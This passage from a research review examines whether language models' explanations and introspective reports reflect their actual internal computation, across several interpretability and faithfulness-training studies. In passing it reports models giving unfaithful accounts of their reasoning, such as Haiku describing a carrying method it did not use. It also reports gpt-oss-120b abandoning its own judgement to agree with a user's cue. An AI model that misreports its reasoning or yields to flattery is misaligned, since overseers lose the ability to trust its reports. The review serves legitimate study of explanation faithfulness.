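The two copies may differ in other ways, so the researchers also controlled where a model could store the preferences. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, didn't learn to report its weights accurately when all its layers had adapters. With adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate, and its choices still had a correlation of at least .75 with the intended weights. The smaller size of these adapters doesn't by itself explain the improvement, because with adapters in only the later layers, the reports had no correlation with the choices or a negative one. Where a model stores a preference therefore affects whether the model can report it.

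Reasoning in writing may help overcome this limit. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, even at stages when its immediate reports were poor, though this result comes from a single training run. Text that a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so information stored too late for an immediate report could still reach the layers that use it. The model might also generate a few hypothetical choices and work out the weights from those.

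Gemma 4, a newer family of open models from Google, showed a partly similar pattern. Only the larger of two sizes, with 31 billion parameters, combined good choices with accurate reports. The accurate version the researchers examined also stored its preferences early, but unlike Qwen3-32B's, its reports didn't lag behind its choices during training.

### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

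If a report is grounded in the preferences behind a model's choices, the same parts of the network should matter for both the report and the choices. Atkinson and colleagues measured this overlap with a score they call attribution similarity.

They trained an additional, very small adapter on top of each of the two copies of Qwen3-32B, using the choices of a character that neither copy had seen. The data and settings were the same for both. They repeated this with other characters and kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the model built on the later copy reported accurately.

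Next, they estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the model's choices. They turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in steps and attributed the change in the model's predictions to the individual parts. They repeated this for the numbers in the model's reports, which gave them two long lists of scores for each adapter.

The attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an adapter's three parts score 4, 3 and 0 for choices.

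| Scores for reports | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 0 | (16 + 9 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 1 |
| 4, 0, 3 | (16 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.64 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (0 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0 |

Each 5 in the calculations is the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared scores.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, importance scores peaked in layer 38 for both choices and reports. In the inaccurate models, they also peaked in layer 38 for reports, but in layer 49 for choices.

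These scores only estimate the effect of changing the adapter, so the researchers also changed it directly. They ranked its matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. Recovering a given share of the adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer matrices in the accurate models.

The score distinguishes the two groups better than it distinguishes individual models. An accurate model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate model. All 32 pairs also use the same two copies of Qwen3-32B, so some of the difference may come from other features of those copies. A comparison within the earlier copy avoids this problem but gives a much weaker result. Across 100 characters, attribution similarity correlated with report accuracy at .20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes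 zero.

A high score is evidence against causal bypassing, where a model chooses by one route and reports by another. It doesn't show that the report is right, because the method finds the parts that produce a model's report, whatever the report says. A model that used the same parts to choose and to report, but reported every weight with the wrong sign, could also score highly. High similarity is therefore better evidence that a report is grounded than that it is accurate, though Atkinson and colleagues call it sufficient evidence of faithfulness.

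Shared parts also don't show that the report describes how the model chooses. The model chooses and reports in separate conversations, so the choice can't have caused the report. Both may instead come from the same source, such as stored information about the character's tastes, which needn't include how the model turns those tastes into a choice.

### Tracing a planted hint

In Eftekharizadeh's hint experiment, the known cause is a sentence within a single conversation saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The algorithm is unknown because nobody has worked out how the models combine this hint with the question.

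The model has to complete a prompt such as "Why did you choose (B)? Because". Eftekharizadeh altered the model's internal activity and measured how far its next-word prediction moved towards the prediction it would make if the hint named a different wrong option. A score of 1 means the prediction moved as far as it does when the hint itself is changed.

One test copied activity from the model's answering pass into its explaining pass. This moved the prediction by 0.194, but activity from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189. The effect therefore had almost nothing to do with the hint's content, and isn't good evidence that the explanation uses information from the answer. Eftekharizadeh traced it to copying activity into the wrong positions in the text. With the positions corrected, the hint's content made no detectable difference. The transplants between months and sums passed this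 kind of test, because the number Llama wrote depended on which number the researchers transplanted.

Another test was to look for a direction in the model's activity that represents a change of hint, say from B to D. Eftekharizadeh recorded how such changes altered the activity at the end of the question and combined the results from many questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the resulting directions accounted for 95% of the variation in how the activity changed on new questions. Removing the activity along them moved the prediction by 0.0028, which is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint but was the largest effect that any of these directions had. Random directions that matched the general spread of the model's activity moved the prediction slightly the other way.

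For the scrambled-label control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option letters for each question used to fit the directions, so that a change from B to D might be recorded as a change from A to C, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The rule set in advance required the scrambled directions to produce clearly less than half of the original effect, but they produced well over half. The result would have looked much more convincing if the random directions had been the only comparison.

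This doesn't rule out a small effect of the hint's content. In two of three runs, the true directions had a measurably larger effect than the scrambled ones. The control may also be too strict, because the scrambled directions come from real differences between hints, and removing them may remove some information about the hint. The hint was also still in the text when the model explained its answer, so the model could have reread it there despite an edit at one position.

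The only result that passed came from Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model whose answers moved by 30 points in response to the hint. Eftekharizadeh replaced the activity along the direction with the value it would have had under the other hint. This moved the prediction by about 0.0005, and edits along scrambled directions moved it only 16% to 23% as much. But the edits along the true directions were nearly three times as large as those along the scrambled ones. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, edits of equal size would raise the scrambled share to between 40% and 65%, and the result might have failed the test.

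Even a clean pass would have been hard to interpret, because the edit changes two things at once. If the hint changes from B to D while the model explains answer B, the expert names a different option and also disagrees with the answer. Either change could affect the explanation. Eftekharizadeh also always fixed the answer at the option in the original hint, so the model sometimes had to explain an answer it hadn't chosen.

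### Asking whether anything has changed

Masked introspection tests more directly whether models have access to their own processing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a model receives an ordinary benchmark question while the experimenter disturbs one part of its computation, for example by setting some of its activity to zero. The model then has to say whether its computation changed and how sure it is. In other versions, it has to say where the change was or what kind of thing changed.

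Besides the sham runs, which leave the computation unaltered, the study uses two other controls. The first adds a random disturbance, ideally one that affects the output as much as the deliberate change does, to test whether the model detects that particular change or just a general disruption. The second uses an undisturbed copy of the model to detect the change from the text alone, because a change can leave visible signs in the output.

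The largest set of tests compared 11,216 pairs of disturbed and sham runs in two models. A person using only the model's reports to pick the disturbed run in each pair would have been right about 50.07% of the time. The study's upper bound on any real advantage over guessing is 0.15 percentage points. That bound excludes pairs with an unreadable answer. If unreadable answers are counted as reports of no change, the result falls below chance, because they were more common in disturbed runs.

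Both models failed in a smaller set of tests. Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change, while Mistral-7B reported one in 95% of disturbed runs and 90% of sham runs. Qwen's confidence did differ, averaging 0.62 in disturbed runs and 0.86 in sham runs. This could mean the model has some access to the change, or just that a disturbance makes it less confident about everything.

Two further tests checked that the disturbance could be detected inside the model and that the method could detect a report of it. Probes at the disturbed layer distinguished disturbed from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes in later layers made no mistakes on 48 test examples. A version of Qwen trained to report one kind of disturbance was right in all 100 disturbed and all 100 sham runs, with disturbances it hadn't seen in training. The study concludes that the information is present in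 the model but isn't expressed in its words. However, Eftekharizadeh's results show that a probe can read information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The random disturbances complicate the claim that no model did better than chance. GLM-4-9B, for example, reported a change in 7% of runs with a deliberate change and 5% of sham runs, but in 38% of runs with a random disturbance. The study attributes such results to general disruption, which is reasonable because a disruption could make a model more likely to say "yes" without detecting the change. But this explanation also means that some internal changes affect the reports.

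### When a model can say where the change was

Models do much better with a different kind of change and question. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled positions in a text and either inserted the pattern for a concept at one of them or inserted nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

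| Model | Correct position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The visible text was the same whether or not the researchers inserted anything, so the models couldn't have found the position by reading. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help them choose among ten labels either. Random patterns of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the success. But the researchers had chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the results reflect favourable conditions.

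Zou and colleagues also found part of the route from the insertion to the report. One group of 32 attention heads affects whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with what it would have been without an insertion, the models answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position from the one they had altered, the models most often named that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because changing a step between the insertion and the report changes the report in a predictable way.

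Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so model size can't fully explain their different results. In the masked-introspection study, the model did slightly worse than chance on 56 pairs of disturbed and sham runs and gave many unreadable answers, whereas Zou and colleagues compared only the scores it gave to the allowed labels. The inserted patterns also represented concepts the model had learned, while setting activity to zero doesn't correspond to any concept. Either difference could have affected the results, but nobody has tested them separately.

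### Do the results conflict?

These researchers largely agree that a report should change when the relevant internal state changes, and that this effect should be compared with the effect of a change that carries no relevant information. For the comparison, Atkinson and colleagues used randomly chosen matrices, Eftekharizadeh used scrambled labels, and the masked-introspection study used sham runs and random disturbances.

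Their findings can all be true because they concern different kinds of report. Atkinson and colleagues asked about preferences that long training had stored in a 32-billion-parameter model. Eftekharizadeh studied a passing influence on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the masked-introspection study disturbed models with up to 15 billion. A model might be able to report a stored preference but not what happened during a particular calculation. Larger models may also be better at both, though the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to report disturbances, so small models can learn at least one narrow kind of report.

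The negative results also differ in what they rule out. Eftekharizadeh's edits gave no convincing evidence that explanations use the hint, but they could have missed a route through other positions or layers. The masked-introspection study puts an upper limit on how informative the models' reports were, but only for the disturbances and questions it used. Those disturbances came from outside the models, so the study doesn't directly show what models can report about their ordinary calculations.

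None of these experiments has a model report the steps of a known algorithm, but the month calculation in Llama 3.1 8B could be used for this. The totals 9 and 21 both stand for September. A researcher could ask the same month question many times, insert the activity for 9 in some trials and for 21 in others, and keep the trials in which Llama answers September. The researcher would then ask Llama what total it had before converting it to a month.

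The visible text would be the same in all these trials, so an explanation based on the text alone wouldn't depend on which number the researcher had inserted. If Llama tended to report 9 after one insertion and 21 after the other, its report would depend on its internal activity. The researcher should also repeat the insertions and ask Llama to name any number. If it still named the inserted one, the insertion might just have made that number a more likely answer to any question.

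## Whether results on known tasks carry over to other explanations

Most of the explanations people want from language models cannot be checked against a known correct answer. A bank might ask why a model rejected a loan application, or a doctor might ask why it preferred one diagnosis to another. Results on sums, mazes and invented shoppers are relevant to these explanations only if models produce both kinds of explanation in much the same way.

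Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have "carried the 1" shows that an explanation can be fluent, confident and wrong about the method, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence of accuracy on other tasks too. This example doesn't show how often other explanations are wrong. Haiku added the numbers in one forward pass and had learned from many school explanations of addition, whereas a model making a loan decision might use several passes and have seen fewer explanations of how such decisions are made.

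A pass is harder to generalize, because a model may learn to describe one kind of task without getting better at describing others. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did no better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves, and struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise finds that success on its introspection benchmark doesn't automatically transfer between models or tasks. The preference-weight experiments are more encouraging, since training models to report randomly chosen preferences also improved their reports of preferences they already had, but the questions took the same form in both cases.

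Checkable tasks also rarely give a model a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues say it is not yet known how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings where a model may try to hide its reasoning.

### Using interpretability results as an answer key

Researchers can study transfer by training a model on explanations they can check and then testing it on new ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question about a model's internals.

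The first question is what a direction in the model's activity represents. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The second question is how the output would change if researchers replaced part of the activity with activity from another prompt. For example, a model completing "Paris is the capital of" might answer Italy instead of France after receiving activity from "Rome is the capital of". The third question is how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint.

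For each kind of question, the researchers trained one model to explain itself and gave a different model the same training. In the first row of the table, Llama 3.1 8B is the model explaining itself, Qwen3-8B is the other model, and the results are an automatic judge's scores out of 100. In the other rows, the two models swap roles, and the results are the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

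| Question | Source of the correct answer | Explaining itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this direction represent? | Published descriptions | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| What if other activity replaced this? | Making the replacement | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| What if the hint were missing? | Removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |

Before training, Qwen answered only 5.0% of the replacement questions and 8.9% of the hint questions correctly.

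The models also handled new queries of the same kind. On directions left out of the training, Llama scored 76.2, while reusing the description of the most similar training direction scored 58.5. Llama could also describe whole patterns of activity, which are more complicated than the single directions it had trained on. A program used these descriptions to predict where each pattern would be active in a text, and its predictions correlated with the real activity at .50 for Llama's descriptions and .21 for Qwen's. But Li and colleagues trained separately for each kind of question, so the results don't show that learning to describe directions helps a model predict the effect of a replacement.

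In the first task, the advantage models have in explaining themselves seems to come from needing activity in a familiar format, which doesn't have to be their own activity. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model whose activity closely resembles Llama 3.1 8B's, described the later model's directions just as well as that model did. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, did worse, but improved when the researchers first trained a converter to match its activity to the smaller model's.

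In the replacement task, the inserted activity mattered little. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it that activity, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score with the activity. Qwen must have got most of its answers from the text and from some knowledge of how it tends to respond.

None of the three questions asks for a procedure. *Position* (2026) sorts self-descriptions into those that explain the difference between two nearly identical cases and those that describe what many cases have in common. Neither type is a list of steps. But a model would be describing the month calculation piece by piece if it correctly answered many questions about replacing one activity with another. For example, a researcher could ask Llama which month it would say is six months after August if the activity for 15 replaced the activity for 14, and the right answer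 would be March.

### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training a model to explain itself changes how it behaves, so an answer key made before training goes out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's explanations can change along with its behavior even when the answer key isn't updated.

Researchers recorded how removing a hint changed Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained Qwen to describe these changes. A penalty discouraged Qwen from drifting away from its original answers, but it still drifted somewhat. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation fitted the new behaviour better 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when Qwen judged whether people in Reddit stories had behaved badly, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse requests from users in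 various roles. Without the penalty, Qwen's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain that behaviour. The copy got 78.5% of the explanations right, compared with about 88% for the model that had the behaviour.

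Qwen could also explain behaviour that the answer key had not covered. While training it to explain how hints affect its answers to ordinary questions, the researchers also taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented things. It then correctly explained how removing a hint would affect its answers to 90.5% of these nonsense questions, and to 79.8% of nonsense questions it hadn't seen. A version without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour.

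Replacing activity at one place inside the model tended to affect the answer and the explanation together. Across many places, the two effects correlated at .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that training led Qwen to reuse the computation behind its answers when explaining them.

The cause is less clear. Guo and colleagues suspected that the answer key has to agree with the model's current behaviour often enough. When they rewrote the key at every training step, explanations followed behaviour if at least 70% of the key was right, but not at 60%. Yet a key made from Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour also worked, although it agreed with Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. A single threshold can't explain both results, and another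 of the researchers' experiments, with different learning rates, also counts against their hypothesis.

Qwen may do all this by simulating itself. The request for an explanation contains the whole multiple-choice question, so the model can work out what it would have answered without the hint and report that. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same possibility for the models in *Looking Inward*. Such a report would automatically change with the model's behaviour and would be produced by the model's own way of answering, but it wouldn't describe that way of answering. A model can predict that it will answer 95 to 36 + 59 just by adding the numbers, even if it can't describe how it adds them.

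### Rewards that need no known algorithm

Researchers can also train a model's explanations directly to match its behaviour, on questions where nobody knows the method. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would have answered without the cue. Training favours reasoning that leads to a correct prediction.

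On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer before training. After training, it detected 87% and raised false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b argued that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user had suggested.

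Results were much weaker when the second question differed in some other way, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets this was because the answers had become more predictable, not the reasoning more informative. Hase and Potts trained models separately on cues and on these general changes and saw no transfer between them. Training on cues that favour an answer also did little for cues that count against an answer.

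*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards an explanation for mentioning an added word or opinion if the addition changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. In one example, a story says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" makes the model answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention that word.

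Training raised the correlation between an added word's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation from near zero to as much as .66, and the correlation reached .69 on datasets not used in training. The effect carried over only weakly from added words to added opinions in Llama 3.1 8B (.18), and not at all in Qwen3-8B. Models trained only to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer learned to do so, but still didn't mention the word in their explanations.

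Cheah and colleagues recorded the influences once, before training, and acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards these records. That would raise the score by moving behaviour to fit the explanations, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. Some researchers might even want this. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains for agreement between a model's descriptions of its conduct, such as which requests it refuses, and its behaviour in other conversations. As Li and colleagues point out, developers could achieve such agreement by training the behaviour to match the explanation. The explanation would then be true without the model having learned anything about itself.

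All these rewards depend on whether changing the input changes the answer. They suit explanations that name an influence on the answer, such as a professor's opinion. They can't teach a model to report which method it used when the possible methods always give the same answer, as the two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 10 do.

### Explanations that help prediction but misstate the method

The failures in arithmetic seem to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to related questions. Depending on the model, the explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

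Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the replacements produced 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, roughly nine-tenths of the 30% to 36% produced by the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations had a small advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write separate reasoning that their explanations could draw on.

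This pattern fits the idea that models mostly explain themselves by describing how people usually make such decisions. The factors people usually consider when diagnosing heart disease are probably close to the ones the model used, so the explanation helps an observer. But people usually add 36 and 59 with the method taught in school, which Haiku didn't use, so describing that method gives a false explanation.

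The prediction test would also have missed Haiku's mistake. If an observer knows that a model adds two-digit numbers correctly, they can predict every answer without an explanation. An explanation then can't improve their predictions, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. In a useful version of the test, observers would predict the model's mistakes instead.

Averages also hide large differences. Explanations delivered 42.8% of the possible improvement on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. A person can't tell from the average whether a particular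 explanation is misleading.

### Where the method breaks down

The networks that researchers understand best, such as the one that adds modulo 113, can't produce language, and a language model attached to such a network may not describe what the network computed. A better approach is to identify the algorithms used by models that can already produce language, as researchers have partly done for the month calculation in Llama 3.1 8B.

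But researchers don't know how even Llama turns 14 into February, and attribution graphs of larger models leave out much of the computation. An explanation may therefore mention a real step that nobody has found. An examiner can still grade the claims that the evidence settles and leave the rest ungraded. Questions about interventions avoid much of this problem, because carrying out the intervention shows the correct answer. For example, Li and colleagues tested whether removing a hint changed Qwen's answer without needing a complete account of how Qwen works.

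When a task has a well-known algorithm, a model can repeat the textbook explanation and sometimes be right without examining its own computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* shows how easily this kind of success can be mistaken for self-knowledge. It re-examines experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only how the network represents words before processing them did as well as Llama or better. In another version, the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the texts, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

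Researchers can address this by using cases where the textbook answer differs from the true one, as it does for Haiku's addition and for shoppers with random tastes. They could also compare two models that solve the same task by different methods. If both models give the same explanation, either it is wrong for at least one of them or it is too vague to distinguish the methods.

An answer key taken from interpretability research will contain that research's errors. Li and colleagues had a person examine 100 of the trained model's descriptions that the automatic judge had scored zero. Only about 28% were clear mistakes by the model, while in 43.5% the published description was vague or wrong. For example, one feature was listed in the key as responding to technical terms, but it actually responded to comparisons and contrasts, such as "rather than", and the model had described it correctly.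 Li and colleagues suggest that their scores may therefore be too low. But they checked only the zeros, and errors in the key can also raise scores, because a model gets full marks for repeating a wrong description.

Training can work despite some of these errors. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models to name the word that had most influenced their classification of a text. They found this word by blanking out one word at a time and measuring the effect on the model's confidence. The resulting answer key was far from perfect, since blanking out the word it gave changed the classification in only 30% to 34% of the texts they checked. Even so, after training on this key, the larger model chose a word that passed this test 26% of the time, up from 14%, on short texts expressing positive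 or negative feelings. The training also improved explanations that named several words, and the model's attempts to rewrite a text so that its classification would change. Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones because a model can learn them, and testing it against the same key wouldn't reveal that it had.

Explanations also vary from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence, and warn that small changes in wording can alter the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models had to give the probability that a word expresses. When they also had to explain their answers, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave much more variable numbers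 for "possible", perhaps because they interpreted the question differently on different runs.

Researchers can deal with much of this randomness by getting the answer first, asking for the explanation many times and reporting how often each claim appears. Randomness also accounts for only part of the shortfall that Mayne and colleagues measured. For Qwen3-32B, explanations gave 35.6% of the possible improvement. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, so randomness explains about a third of the gap between 35.6% and 100%. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it explains about a seventh.
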